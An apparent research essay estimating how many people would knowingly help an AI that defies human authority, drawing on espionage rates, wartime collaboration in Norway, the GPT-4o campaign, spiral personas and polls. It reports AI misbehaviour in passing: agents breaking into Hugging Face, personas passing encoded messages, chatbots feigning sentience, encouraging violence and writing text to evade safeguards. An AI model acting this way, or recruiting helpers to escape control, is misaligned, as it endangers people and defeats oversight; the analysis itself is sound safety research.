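| Nazi Party members in Germany | about 11 per cent of the population | 1 in 9 | German History in Documents and Images |

Norwegians applied to fight for Germany at more than 2,000 times the rate at which Americans with security clearances spied out of loyalty. Even if nine in ten such spies escaped detection, the ratio would still be more than 200. But the acts were very different, because spying is a secret crime against a government still in power, while volunteers for the Waffen-SS had the approval of the people running the country.

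The growth of NS is a fairer measure of how much control matters, because the country and the party stayed the same. Its membership increased roughly a hundredfold within four years of the invasion. The members who joined under occupation must have included many who would never have joined a powerless party.

A hunted AI would be in a position more like Cuba's than Germany's, because its helpers would risk prison and it would have no police force to protect them. Judging by the spying figures, perhaps one in a million to one in 100,000 people with useful access would help it out of conviction over several years. This range allows for undetected spies, but it assumes that an AI would attract people about as much as a foreign state does, and nobody knows whether it would.

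If an AI took control of a country, one or two per cent of the population might openly join its side. Most would be opportunists, but it would still have more committed followers than a hunted AI would, because existing sympathisers could act without fear of arrest and new believers might join them. The best available guide to the number of committed followers is the Norwegian guess of one in 10,000 to one in a few hundred.

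An AI that seems to be winning but controls nothing yet falls between these extremes. The wartime figures are an ambiguous guide to how many people would side with it. Some Norwegians joined because they expected Germany to win, but German troops already occupied their country. An AI might therefore attract far fewer people if it were only expected to win than if it already controlled their wages, electricity and police.

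### How far the comparison holds

The occupiers had advantages that an AI would lack. They could appoint supporters to public office, and the SS expected its Norwegian volunteers to take key posts in the police and administration of occupied Norway after serving at the front. The SS also appealed to a shared Germanic heritage and the warrior spirit of the Vikings, and no AI could claim to be the Norwegians' natural ally on those grounds. A German victory would have left most collaborators alive, whereas people might reasonably doubt an AI's promise to spare its helpers.

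An AI would also have no existing party to build on. In January 1942, NS members made up 2.4 per cent of the population in Hedmark county, where the party had been relatively strong before the war, and 0.3 per cent in Sogn og Fjordane, which was under the same occupation. This suggests that an AI would find fewer followers than an occupier with a local party. But that existing support can be small, since NS had only a few hundred members when the Germans arrived. Movements for AI rights or AI successors might offer a similar starting point, although their members haven't agreed to help a hostile system and most might refuse.

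In other ways an AI could find helpers more easily than a foreign state can. Among the Americans who began spying after 1990, 60 per cent volunteered, and Herbig found that they most often did so by contacting an embassy, which takes planning and risks being noticed. A person who already talked to an AI every day could offer help without going anywhere. But eight of the 209 Americans avoided prosecution by defecting to the country they had helped, and an AI in hiding would have no country where its helpers could escape.

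An AI might also be useful to its helpers every day, by doing their work, advising them on an illness or keeping them company. A foreign government rarely gives an ordinary spy anything comparable. Some people might protect the AI because they would lose its help if the authorities shut it down.

That kind of dependence wouldn't make most of them committed followers. Thousands of Norwegians earned their living working for the Germans. Officials first estimated that 7,000 or 8,000 people had profited improperly from the occupation, a count that left out ordinary labourers. Someone who kept using a hostile AI because their job depended on it would be in much the same position as those labourers.

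## What people attached to AI systems have done so far

Some people already rely on a chatbot for company or advice, and a few are devoted to one. Their actions are better evidence than survey answers because acting means giving something up, if only time. These actions can show that a group exists, but not how large it would become if an AI asked for help. So far these people have signed petitions, paid for a video in Times Square, founded an advocacy group and posted a great many messages that chatbots wrote. None of them is known to have become a committed follower.

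### Attachment in the companies' data

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show potentially heightened emotional attachment to it, and about 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had just over 800 million weekly users at the time, so the newsletter Platformer put the totals at 1.2 million and 560,000 people. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users. At the same rates, the totals would be 1.8 million and 840,000, though some people are in both groups.

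The rates may have changed since then. OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o, a model with an unusually devoted following, and has trained newer models to encourage users to spend time with other people. The estimates cover only one week, so more people would show these signs at some point in a year.

OpenAI's system is meant to detect attachment that harms a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Because such attachment is rare, even a low error rate could mean that most flagged users are false positives. Suppose 5 in 10,000 users are attached in this way, and the system flags all of them along with 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. It would flag about 15 in 10,000 users, matching the 0.15 per cent OpenAI published, but two-thirds of those flagged would be false positives. OpenAI accepts some false positives to miss fewer real cases, but does not say how many false positives there are.

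Even a perfect count of users attached to AI systems would not measure how many people would side with an AI against other humans. Someone who neglects their friends to talk to ChatGPT may have no opinion about who should control it. The count would also miss an engineer who has no attachment to an AI but would, on principle, smuggle out a model that was due to be deleted.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has measured something closer to allegiance. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, partly to find "authority projection", which in severe cases means that the user treats the AI as a sovereign or a god. Some users called Claude "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions and wrote "I submit". Anthropic puts the rate of severe authority projection at 1 in 3,900 conversations,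 or about 385 in the sample. Severe attachment, in which a person's sense of who they are depends on the AI, appeared in 1 in 1,200.

These rates count conversations, so nobody can convert them into numbers of people. The 385 conversations could have come from 385 people, or from 40 people who each had nine or ten. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. About 26,000 of those would involve severe authority projection, but the number of users having them is unknown.

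Some of the submission may also be play. Milder forms of every other behaviour in the study were more common than severe ones, but severe authority projection was about twice as common as the moderate kind. If people moved gradually from respect to worship, there should have been more moderate cases. Many of the severe cases may therefore be something separate, such as erotic role-play, which would fit the users who asked Claude to "discipline" or "punish" them. Play seems less likely to explain the users who let Claude direct their finances or decisions about their physical safety.

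Another Claude model did the rating. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but some conversations it rated severe may still have been only moderate. An earlier screening step dropped about a tenth of the relevant conversations. It also removed any in which the user showed malicious intent, because the researchers didn't think an AI should empower people to do harm. A user who was plotting a crime with Claude, or on its behalf, would therefore be missing from the results.

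The study found that in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, people seemed to have acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed. They cancelled subscriptions, sent confrontational messages, ended relationships or prepared public announcements. None of the examples involves someone acting for Claude's sake. Anthropic found that users had generally asked for the guidance and that Claude had not pushed them in a particular direction. The data therefore describe how people behave with an AI that isn't trying to recruit them.

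### The campaign to save GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o permanently on 13 February. Users objected again, partly because they found the newer model cold, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune.

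By mid-February a petition to bring back GPT-4o had 21,900 signatures, according to GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026). OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026) converts this to 800,000 people, which would be about 37 for every signature. But only paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o by then, so the 0.1 per cent probably understates how many people missed it. Some signers may also have been former users or people who had never used it.

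In the AIMS survey, 35.6 per cent of US adults with an opinion said they would consider joining a public demonstration against the mistreatment of sentient AIs. Taken literally, that could be as many as 94 million people. The petition attracted about one signature for every 4,300 of those people, although signing takes a minute and was open to anyone in the world. Reports on the campaign give the number of signatures and posts, but none seems to give the size of a street protest.

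This comparison is a little unfair as a test of the survey, because most people don't think GPT-4o was sentient or that retiring it was mistreatment, and many Americans never heard about the petition. But the comparison still suggests that very few people will recognise a real case as the kind they had in mind when they answered.

The most visible public event was a birthday tribute to GPT-4o. TechRadar's *OpenAI a tourné la page GPT-4o* reports that in May 2026, two years after the model's launch, fans put a video on a screen in Times Square in New York. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* reports that users in China, where people need special software to reach ChatGPT, organised online and wrote to OpenAI's investors, including Microsoft and SoftBank.

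Many complaints were about how OpenAI treated its customers. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University studied 1,482 posts on X from the first protest in August 2025. More than a fifth called the model a companion, and more than a third described it as something beyond a tool. Posts that described the change as "forced" or "imposed" contained twice as many claims about rights, consent and autonomy, which Clubic presents as the rights of users. One person wrote that choosing whom to talk to was a fundamental right. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accuses OpenAI of breaking its promises and giving too little notice. It calls the retirement the "unethical liquidation of a sophisticated cognitive asset", which could describe either a victim or property.

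Some campaigners have the same goal as the engineer who copies a condemned model's weights, but they have pursued it openly. *Save GPT-4o* (2026), a separate petition, points out that Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, and asks OpenAI to let users carry GPT-4o forward. The campaign was still going in October, when OpenAI was about to withdraw the earliest version of the model from developers. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a proposal that a supporter known as BlueBeba posted on 7 October. The proposal asks OpenAI to release the weights under a suitable licence, but not the training data or methods.

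None of this makes the campaigners committed followers. They know GPT-4o is an AI and many act from conviction, but the model was not defying anyone when OpenAI retired it. Some users reportedly sent OpenAI employees death threats that the model had written, though this is unconfirmed. Anyone who did so probably committed a crime, and came closer to the definition than anyone who signed a petition. Whether they met it would depend on whether the model set out to intimidate the staff or only wrote what the user asked for.

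### An AI rights group

The United Foundation of AI Rights (UFAIR) describes itself as led partly by AIs. Michael Samadi, a businessman from Texas, founded it after long conversations with a ChatGPT persona called Maya. Futurism's *Everybody Hurts* reports the group's claims that it consists of three humans and seven AIs and that the AIs asked for its creation. eWeek's *Debate About AI Rights and Welfare Includes Concerns About Mental Health Risks* counts three humans and nine AIs. The number of AIs means little, because anyone can open another chat and give it a name.

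The group has only three people, and what they have done is legal. Maya has written blog posts criticising people who deny AI consciousness, some of them with Samadi. The foundation's stated mission is for humans and AIs to be "equal partners in shaping our shared destiny". Even so, if the foundation's account is accurate, Samadi set up an organisation because a chatbot asked him to, which took far more effort than signing a petition.

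### Spiral personas

A larger group of people has done unpaid work for chatbots without founding anything so formal. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes users who came to believe they had awakened a conscious being inside a chatbot, usually GPT-4o. Lopez calls these chatbot characters spiral personas because they wrote at length about spirals, recursion and their own awareness. There were few cases before April 2025, when the number rose sharply.

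A typical user then began posting on Reddit on the persona's behalf. Many users shared "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few, and they worked about half the time. Users also made "spores", files that record a persona's character so that it can continue in a new chat or on another company's model. Others set up websites and forums, campaigned for AI rights, or published manifestos that were often meant to end up in the training data of future models. By the summer, some accounts were posting almost entirely AI-written text.

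In a few cases the personas' projects were about power. They produced plans for a successor to human civilisation, which Lopez found silly and unrealistic. Two personas also switched to encoded text mid-conversation, and the people copying messages between them probably no longer understood them. Lopez decoded some of the messages and found commitments to non-violence. But if the personas had been planning something harmful, the people copying the messages would have been dupes.

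Lopez guessed that between 2,000 and tens of thousands of people were involved. The estimate is rough because Lopez searched Reddit and a few other sites by hand, and the same person can have several accounts. Most people post little or nothing online, so if the users of these personas are no different, those who post could be a small part of a group of a million or more. But most of the group would already be visible if the personas turn quiet people into frequent posters. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* gives the same account in much the same words, so it isn't independent confirmation, and there seems to be no later count. The activity declined noticeably from August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o.

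It isn't clear why people did this. Lopez compares the personas to parasites, because most of them seemed to reinforce their users' false beliefs. A reader objected that the users might be misguided altruists who saw themselves as giving humanitarian aid to sentient beings in trouble. The reader's explanation is more worrying, because it would mean that some users acted from conviction and could be counted as committed followers. But few of them needed much commitment, since posting text on a forum is free and legal. They also had little reason to think they were helping an AI against other people.

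Someone can care about the personas and still want to contain them. Lopez started an archive of spores as a gesture of goodwill, but also advised AI companies to remove all spiral material from their training data.

### Three individuals

Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who concluded in 2022 that the LaMDA chatbot was sentient, is the best-known insider to have taken an AI's side. He said that LaMDA wanted Google to ask for its consent before experimenting on it, and that he invited a lawyer to his home to speak with LaMDA at its request. He also published a transcript of his conversations with LaMDA. Google suspended him for breaking its confidentiality rules and then fired him.

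Lemoine knew that LaMDA was a program, and he broke his employer's rules out of conviction. He doesn't count as a committed follower, because LaMDA had not defied Google or harmed anyone. He went to a lawyer and the press, as a whistleblower might, and nothing suggests that he tried to copy the model. His case shows that an insider can believe an AI is a person and still try to help it openly, though one case can't show what most employees would do.

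Jaswant Singh Chail's crime was far more serious, but it had little to do with helping an AI. On Christmas Day 2021, aged 19, he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the weeks before, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages, many of them sexual, with Sarai, an AI companion he had created on the app Replika. When he told Sarai that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. In 2023 a court sentenced him to nine years in custody, beginning in a psychiatric hospital.

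Chail wanted revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which British-led troops killed hundreds of Indians. Before he created Sarai, he had applied for jobs in the armed forces and the police to get close to the royal family. The plan was therefore his own, and Sarai had nothing to gain from it. He also told a psychiatrist that he had thought Sarai was an angel, so it is doubtful whether he knew what he was talking to. The case shows that a chatbot can encourage someone who already intends to kill, which is dangerous even if nobody ever sides with an AI.

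The third person came closer to taking an AI's side. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the conversations of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm from using chatbots. One of them declared their love for the chatbot and believed that it was sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide, and that they therefore had to kill the company's employees. This person died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The case summary doesn't mention an attack.

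This person was apparently ready to kill for AIs, and the motive was neither money nor fear. But the genocide was a delusion, and no AI was fighting OpenAI. Moore and colleagues looked for people whom chatbots had harmed, partly through a support group and news stories, so one case in 19 doesn't show how common such beliefs are. The chatbots also made matters worse by misrepresenting themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of their messages and encouraging violent thoughts in a third of the cases where users disclosed them.

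The table applies the three tests of a committed follower to each case.

| Case | Knew it was an AI | Knew it was acting against human interests or lawful authority | Helped it from conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o campaigners | Yes | No, it was not | Many did |
| UFAIR's founders | Yes | No, it was not | Apparently |
| Users of spiral personas | Yes, though many thought it was conscious | Mostly no; a few personas wrote takeover plans | Some did |
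| Lemoine | Yes | No, it was not | Yes |
| Chail | Doubtful | No, the plan was his own | No |
| The user who wanted to kill OpenAI employees | Yes | No, it was not | Intended to |

The middle column rules out every case, usually because of the AI rather than the person. None of these people was dealing with an AI that had turned on humans, so none of them refused to help one.

### Has anyone helped an AI against its operators?

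As of mid-October 2026, there appears to be no documented case of a person knowingly helping an AI that was acting against its operators. One could have arisen in July, when OpenAI agents in a security test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The agents helped one another, and no human accomplice is known.

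People help chatbots get around their makers' rules in small ways. Another user in Moore and colleagues' study asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into conversation after conversation. This was part of a long sexual role-play, which the user may mainly have wanted to continue. If we counted everyone who has done something similar as a follower, we would get a very large number but learn almost nothing about who would help a dangerous system.

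The lack of documented cases of people helping an AI against other humans is weak evidence that such people are rare, because few AIs have asked for that kind of help. When spiral personas seemed to ask for small favours, thousands of people may have agreed. Nobody knows whether those people would also have agreed to break the law.

Most admirers of an AI couldn't do much for it. GPT-4o's weights are on OpenAI's servers, so even a devoted user has no way to rescue it. Some models are free to download, and someone who is fond of one of those can legally keep a copy.

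Someone who helped an AI only by hiding a copy of it might also go unnoticed, and a company that caught an employee making a copy could dismiss them quietly. Sabotage or an attack on staff would be much more likely to reach the news, so the absence of reports is stronger evidence that these haven't happened than that no one has hidden a copy.

The GPT-4o campaign gives a rough upper bound on the rate of serious crime. If none of the 21,900 people who signed the petition committed theft, sabotage or violence for the model, the rule of three puts the rate below about one in 7,300. That is comparable to the share of Trump's more radical sympathisers who entered the Capitol. But nobody has checked what the signatories did, and they had little to gain from a crime. OpenAI had already given in to lawful protest once, and the signatories were not hearing from GPT-4o that lawful protest would not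 be enough this time.

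## A worked estimate and its uncertainty

Surveys and past cases allow a rough estimate of the number of committed followers in the United States, where most of the surveys took place. The calculation multiplies about 270 million adults by the share who sympathise with AI and by the conversion rate. Ranges described below as assumed are the author's own judgement, and someone else could reasonably choose differently.

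### Why survey shares can't be multiplied

The easiest mistake is to multiply poll results together without considering whether the views are related. In late 2024, 17 per cent of the main sample surveyed by Pauketat and colleagues said that sentient AI already exists. In the Global Dialogues, 37 per cent said AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. The product, 6.3 per cent, is the share of people who hold both views only if the views are unrelated. They probably aren't, since people who see more of a mind in language models also tend to trust AI more.

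Without knowing how the views are related, it is only possible to say how small or large the overlap could be. Picture 100 people, of whom 17 think an AI is sentient and 37 prefer its decisions. All 17 could be among the 37, or none of them could, because 17 and 37 make only 54 and there is room for both groups without any overlap. The overlap is therefore between 0 and 17 per cent. For any two shares *a* and *b*, written as fractions, the rule is:

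max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ share holding both views ≤ min(*a*, *b*)

The lower limit is above zero only when the shares add up to more than 100 per cent, as they did in the AIMS figures on respect for sentient AIs and on banning them.

Even these limits don't describe any real population, because they combine a figure of 17 per cent from American adults with one of 37 per cent from people around the world. The Collective Intelligence Project got almost the same worldwide result, 36.6 per cent, in a later round with 1,103 participants in 69 countries. This suggests that figure is stable, but it doesn't show what Americans would say.

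Multiplying more poll results together makes the error worse. If 20 per cent of people hold each of five pro-AI attitudes, multiplying the five figures gives about 1 in 3,000. But the same 20 per cent might hold all five, and then the estimate would be too low by a factor of about 600.

### Who belongs in the pool

Nobody needs all of these attitudes to side with an AI. One person may do it because they think the AI is suffering, another because they think it would govern better, and a third because they love it. The pool of sympathisers therefore includes everyone who has at least one of the relevant attitudes, and it has limits of its own:

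max(*a*, *b*) ≤ share holding at least one view ≤ min(1, *a* + *b*)

That gives a range of 37 to 54 per cent for the two polls. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that 11 per cent of respondents in the Global Dialogues would consider a romantic relationship with an AI. Adding this group raises the upper limit to 65 per cent and leaves the lower limit at 37.

A pool that large would consist mostly of people with a mild opinion about politicians or chatbots. It is more useful to count only people who say an AI is already sentient or who strongly support giving AI government power. For the low figure, Pauketat and colleagues found 11 per cent in the first group on Prolific, and subtracting a point for careless answers leaves 10. The high figure is the 17 per cent from the main sample plus the 20 per cent of young voters who strongly supported AI control of policy in the Rasmussen poll,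 which makes 37, or roughly 40 with some room for smaller groups. Older Americans are probably less keen, so 40 per cent is generous. The assumed pool is therefore 10 to 40 per cent of adults, or 27 to 108 million people.

Other definitions would give very different pools. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans who should read their medical scans if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human. Only 3 per cent wanted to rely solely on the AI, while 81 per cent wanted both the AI and a human. If the pool were people who would leave humans out of a decision, it might be about 8 million. A pool defined by confidence in AI would be much larger. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 46 per cent of respondents were confident in August 2026 that AI would act in the public interest. But most Democrats and most Republicans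 in that survey also wanted strict regulation of AI, so confidence in AI can't be taken as opposition to human control.

### An illustration with round numbers

Suppose that 5 to 20 per cent of adults sympathise with AI and that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 of them would help it against other people. These numbers are only for illustration. The middle values are 10 per cent and 1 in 1,000, so the central estimate is:

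270 million × 0.10 × 0.001 = 27,000 followers

Each middle value is the geometric mean of the bottom and top of its range, so multiplying the bottom by some factor gives the middle, and multiplying the middle by the same factor gives the top. This suits quantities that could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

Combining both low values gives 1,350 followers, and combining both high values gives 540,000. But the two guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction, and by the full amount, to reach either extreme. If the errors are independent, some of them will cancel out. The pool could be wrong by a factor of 2 in each direction and the conversion rate by a factor of 10. On a logarithmic scale, those are distances of 0.30 and 1.00. Independent distances combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

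√(0.30² + 1.00²) ≈ 1.04

A distance of 1.04 is a factor of about 11. Dividing and multiplying 27,000 by 11 gives a range of about 2,400 to 300,000.

### Replacing the round numbers

The illustrative conversion rate is too high for this pool of people, who have only answered a pollster. Rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 are typical of movements such as Aum Shinrikyo, whose members had already joined a cause. The closest match for this pool is Americans who support equal rights for animals. Between 1 in 3.6 million and 1 in 110,000 of them committed serious crimes for the cause.

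A range for AI should start above 1 in 3.6 million, because convictions miss many offenders. Its upper end should be well above 1 in 110,000, because someone can qualify as a committed follower by hiding a file at home, which is much easier than arson, and because an AI could approach each sympathiser individually. This estimate therefore assumes a range of 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. The upper end is about 100 times the most generous estimate for animal activists, and there is no evidence so far from AI supporters that it should be higher.

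| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 270 million | 270 million | 270 million | Rounded population figure |
| Share who sympathise | 10% | 20% | 40% | Assumed, from polls on sentience and AI government |
| Conversion rate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Assumed, from fringe causes |
| Committed followers | 27 | 1,700 | 108,000 | Product of the rows above |

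The central estimate is that, over several years, about 1,700 people would help an AI that was defying human authority if it asked them to and did not look likely to win. This is far below the illustrative 27,000. If the errors are independent, the range is about 50 to 58,000 people.

The errors may not be independent, however. A loose definition of "sympathiser" puts more people in the pool but lowers the share of them who would act. If a large pool always came with a low rate, and a small pool with a high one, the range would narrow to about 110 to 27,000. But a persuasive AI might make people both more sympathetic and more willing to act, and the range could then be as wide as the one in the bottom row of the table.

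### What would narrow the range

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the conversion rate. It accounts for about 92 per cent of the spread in the illustration and 96 per cent in the revised estimate, measured by the squares of the logarithmic distances. A poll that fixed the pool at exactly 20 per cent would narrow the range only slightly, from between 50 and 58,000 to between 54 and 54,000.

The sampling error that pollsters usually report matters even less. In the AIMS survey, it is about 2.3 points either way on the 17 per cent, or roughly a seventh of it. Growing belief in AI sentience would have a larger but still modest effect. Pauketat and colleagues found that 35 per cent of their main sample thought sentient AI was possible. If all of them came to believe it already existed, this part of the pool would roughly double, and so would the number of followers it supplied.

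Better evidence on the conversion rate would help far more. If researchers could show that it was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, the estimate would narrow to about 450 to 6,500 people, even with the pool as uncertain as it is now. The experiment in which participants keep a chatbot running at another person's expense could be a first step.

### Comparing the estimate with other evidence

Surveys can't test these numbers. The central estimate is about one adult in 160,000, so a poll would need 160,000 respondents to include one real follower on average. Even the 540,000 at the top of the illustrative range is only 0.2 per cent of adults, well below the detection floor of about 1 per cent in the earlier example. A careful survey could at most rule out several million followers.

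Espionage is a better check because it provides a rate from people who broke the law. The earlier range for people who might help a hunted AI out of conviction was 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000. Applying that range to every US adult gives 270 to 2,700 followers, which includes the central estimate of 1,700. The agreement is encouraging, but the spies had security clearances and something valuable to give away. An ordinary person has less to offer an AI, although hiding a copy is also less risky than selling secrets.

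The occupation of Norway gives much higher numbers. Between one in 10,000 and one in 300 Norwegians may have helped the Germans out of conviction. If the same share of people helped an AI, it would have 27,000 to 900,000 followers in the United States. The illustrative central estimate of 27,000 is at the bottom of this range, so it would be more plausible for a country that an AI had already taken over than for one where the police were still hunting it.

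The behaviour of GPT-4o's admirers is weak evidence against the highest rates. The petition gives a rough upper bound of 1 in 7,300 for serious crimes, which is lower than 1 in 1,000 but consistent with the central rate of 1 in 32,000. Signatories are probably more devoted than the average sympathiser, so the pool's rate should be lower than theirs. But we can infer little from this bound about how many people would hide a file that an AI sent them.

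### Hiding, fighting and winning

The same formula gives different answers depending on what the AI is doing. All of the ranges in this table are assumed.

| Situation | Share who sympathise | Conversion rate | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is in hiding | 10% to 40% | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 540 | 50 to 6,000 |
| The AI is openly in conflict with people | 2% to 20% | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,700 | 130 to 22,000 |
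| The AI seems to be winning | Not used | Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 300 of all adults | 16,000 | 270 to 900,000 |

An AI in hiding keeps its sympathisers because most of them don't know what it has done. But it can approach only a few without being caught, and they may suspect a trap. Few sympathisers therefore get the chance to side with it, which keeps the conversion rate low.

Open conflict would shrink the pool of sympathisers but raise the share who act. Most sympathisers would presumably abandon an AI that was attacking people, so the table assumes that the pool shrinks by between half and four-fifths. Those who remained would know what they were supporting and could easily find out how to help. They would be more like the Americans who thought force was justified to restore Trump, of whom about one in 10,000 entered the Capitol. In the central case, the smaller pool and the higher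 rate give the same 1,700 as the general estimate, partly because of the ranges chosen. An AI that had killed many people would probably lose more supporters than the table assumes.

The third row starts from wartime and espionage rates, which are already shares of a whole population or workforce, so multiplying them by a pool of sympathisers would count the same restriction twice. A winning AI might attract no more believers than a foreign government attracts spies, or as many as an occupying army attracts. The range covers both because there is too little evidence to choose a point between them. If an AI took control and 1 or 2 per cent of US adults openly joined it, matching the wartime rate in Norway, that would be 2.7 to 5.4 million people, of whom perhaps one in three at most would be committed followers.

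### Why the US figure can't be scaled up

Karnofsky's figure of 5 billion people of working age is about 18.5 times the number of US adults. Multiplying 1,700 by 18.5 gives about 31,000 followers worldwide. This assumes that every country has the same pool and conversion rate as the United States, but the polls show that attitudes differ greatly between countries.

Conversion rates may differ even more. In Norway, membership of the collaborationist party differed eightfold between two counties under the same occupier. Countries differ in their policing and in their penalties for helping a fugitive AI, and some people have much more reason than others to want their government gone. If half the world's adults had the American rate and the other half had a rate ten times as high, the total would be 5.5 times the scaled-up figure. The total could also be much lower, because an AI would have trouble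 reaching the many people who rarely use the internet. A world estimate needs conversion rates from several very different countries, and there isn't yet a good one even for the United States.

### Numbers, skills and access

The estimate doesn't measure what followers would be able to do, which could vary enormously between groups of the same size. One group of 1,700 might consist of teenagers with laptops, while another might include a data-centre manager and three people who could copy a model's weights.

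It also can't show how many followers work at AI companies. Suppose 5,000 people in the United States can reach the weights of the most advanced models, a number assumed only for this example. If followers were as common among them as among other adults, the expected number would be 0.03, or about a 3 per cent chance of even one. If we don't assume followers are equally common in both groups, the same limits on overlapping groups allow any number from zero to all 1,700, and 0.03 is only one point in that range. In principle, a company could employ dozens of followers even if they were extremely rare in the country as a whole.

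*The Rise of Parasitic AI* reports that chatbots' spiral personas have attracted people as varied as teenage boys, grandmothers, homeless addicts and successful developers. In this informal search, heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism were among the strongest predictors of who was drawn in. A developer might be able to help a fugitive AI in ways that most of the others couldn't.

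The membership of the pool can also change without affecting its size. According to Rutgers University, overall confidence that AI would act in the public interest hardly moved between late 2024 and August 2026, but it fell from 56 to 44 per cent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 per cent among Republicans. If a similar shift happened among potential followers, people with useful jobs could move into or out of the pool while the total stayed the same.

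### Estimates by other people

No one seems to have published an estimate of the number of committed followers. The nearest figures are for people who worship chatbots or lose touch with reality while using them, and those people aren't necessarily willing to help an AI against other people.

*In Search Of AI Psychosis*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates how often people become psychotic after talking to chatbots too much. Its survey asked 4,156 readers whether this had happened to them or to anyone among their family, co-workers and 100 closest friends. If each respondent answered for 150 people, the survey covered 623,400 people and found 77 cases, or about 1 in 8,000. The post rounds this to 1 in 10,000 a year. Only about a tenth of the clearly described cases involved someone who had no known risk factors and became fully psychotic, so the stricter estimate is 1 in 100,000.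 For US adults, these rates would mean 27,000 or 2,700 cases a year. The 27,000 figure matches the illustrative central estimate only by coincidence.

The post also tests the method on people with identical twins and people named Michael. The survey estimated their shares at 0.3 and 1.2 per cent, close to the true 0.4 and 1.3 per cent. The check is sensible, but both groups are more than 20 times as common as the reported psychosis, so a few mistaken answers would barely change their estimates.

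A different survey suggests that such estimates depend heavily on wording. In the Global Dialogues, one person in seven reported having a friend who showed "reality-distorting experiences" from using AI. That is about eight times the share of the blog's readers (1.7 per cent) who reported a case among people close to them. The gap is large even after allowing that the two surveys had very different participants and that "reality-distorting" could cover a friend who has become too sure of a strange theory.

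Asking about friends could in principle help find committed followers, because each respondent provides information about many people. The central estimate implies about four followers among the 623,400 people covered. But if one respondent in 1,000 reported a follower by mistake, that would add about four false reports. Followers would also have good reason to hide their actions from their friends, as Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers did for 30 years.

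The blogger Andy Masley assumes that 10,000 people believe chatbots are God, though he says nobody has good numbers. That would be 1 in 100,000 of a billion weekly chatbot users. He compares it with the 2.25 million users who would be especially prone to religious delusions if such people were as common among chatbot users as among everyone else. On those numbers, only about 1 in 225 of the people most at risk would have come to believe this.

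The estimate of 1,700 followers, or 1 in 160,000 adults, is roughly compatible with these figures. Helping an AI against other people should be rarer than having false beliefs about one, since it takes both conviction and a willingness to break the law. But the groups only partly overlap, since a committed follower may have no delusions.

### Is the number worth having?

A sceptic could reasonably say that multiplying guesses only produces another guess, even if it looks more impressive. The number 1,700 looks like a measurement, and people may repeat it after they have forgotten how it was made. Changing the lowest plausible conversion rate from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million, without any new evidence, would also lower the central estimate to 540.

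The criticism of the central figure is correct. "Between dozens and tens of thousands" is a more honest summary of the general estimate than 1,700, and it shouldn't be treated as a forecast. *In Search Of AI Psychosis* is similarly modest about its own number, calling it "an order-of-magnitude estimate in the total absence of any other attempt". That defence is weaker for this estimate, because the blog at least asked people about cases they knew of, while nobody has yet observed a committed follower.

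The calculation is more reliable as a guide to which guess matters most. The pool can't be larger than 100 per cent of adults, and even Quinnipiac's strict question produced 3 per cent, so the plausible definitions differ by a factor of about 30. The conversion rates of the fringe causes range from 1 in 3.6 million to 1 in 50, a factor of 72,000. The conversion rate is therefore the largest source of uncertainty, even with different middle values. Two people who disagree about the total can also use the calculation to find which guess they disagree on. If one thinks that 1 in 1,000 sympathisers would act and the other thinks it is 1 in 100,000, another poll on AI sentience won't settle their argument.

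A harder problem is that the formula may leave something out. It counts only people who already sympathise with AI, so it misses anyone who would help one out of hatred for humankind. It also takes its rates from causes led by humans, who could not talk privately with every supporter each day. If daily conversations with an AI can persuade people to do things that no earlier movement could, the true number could be above the range.
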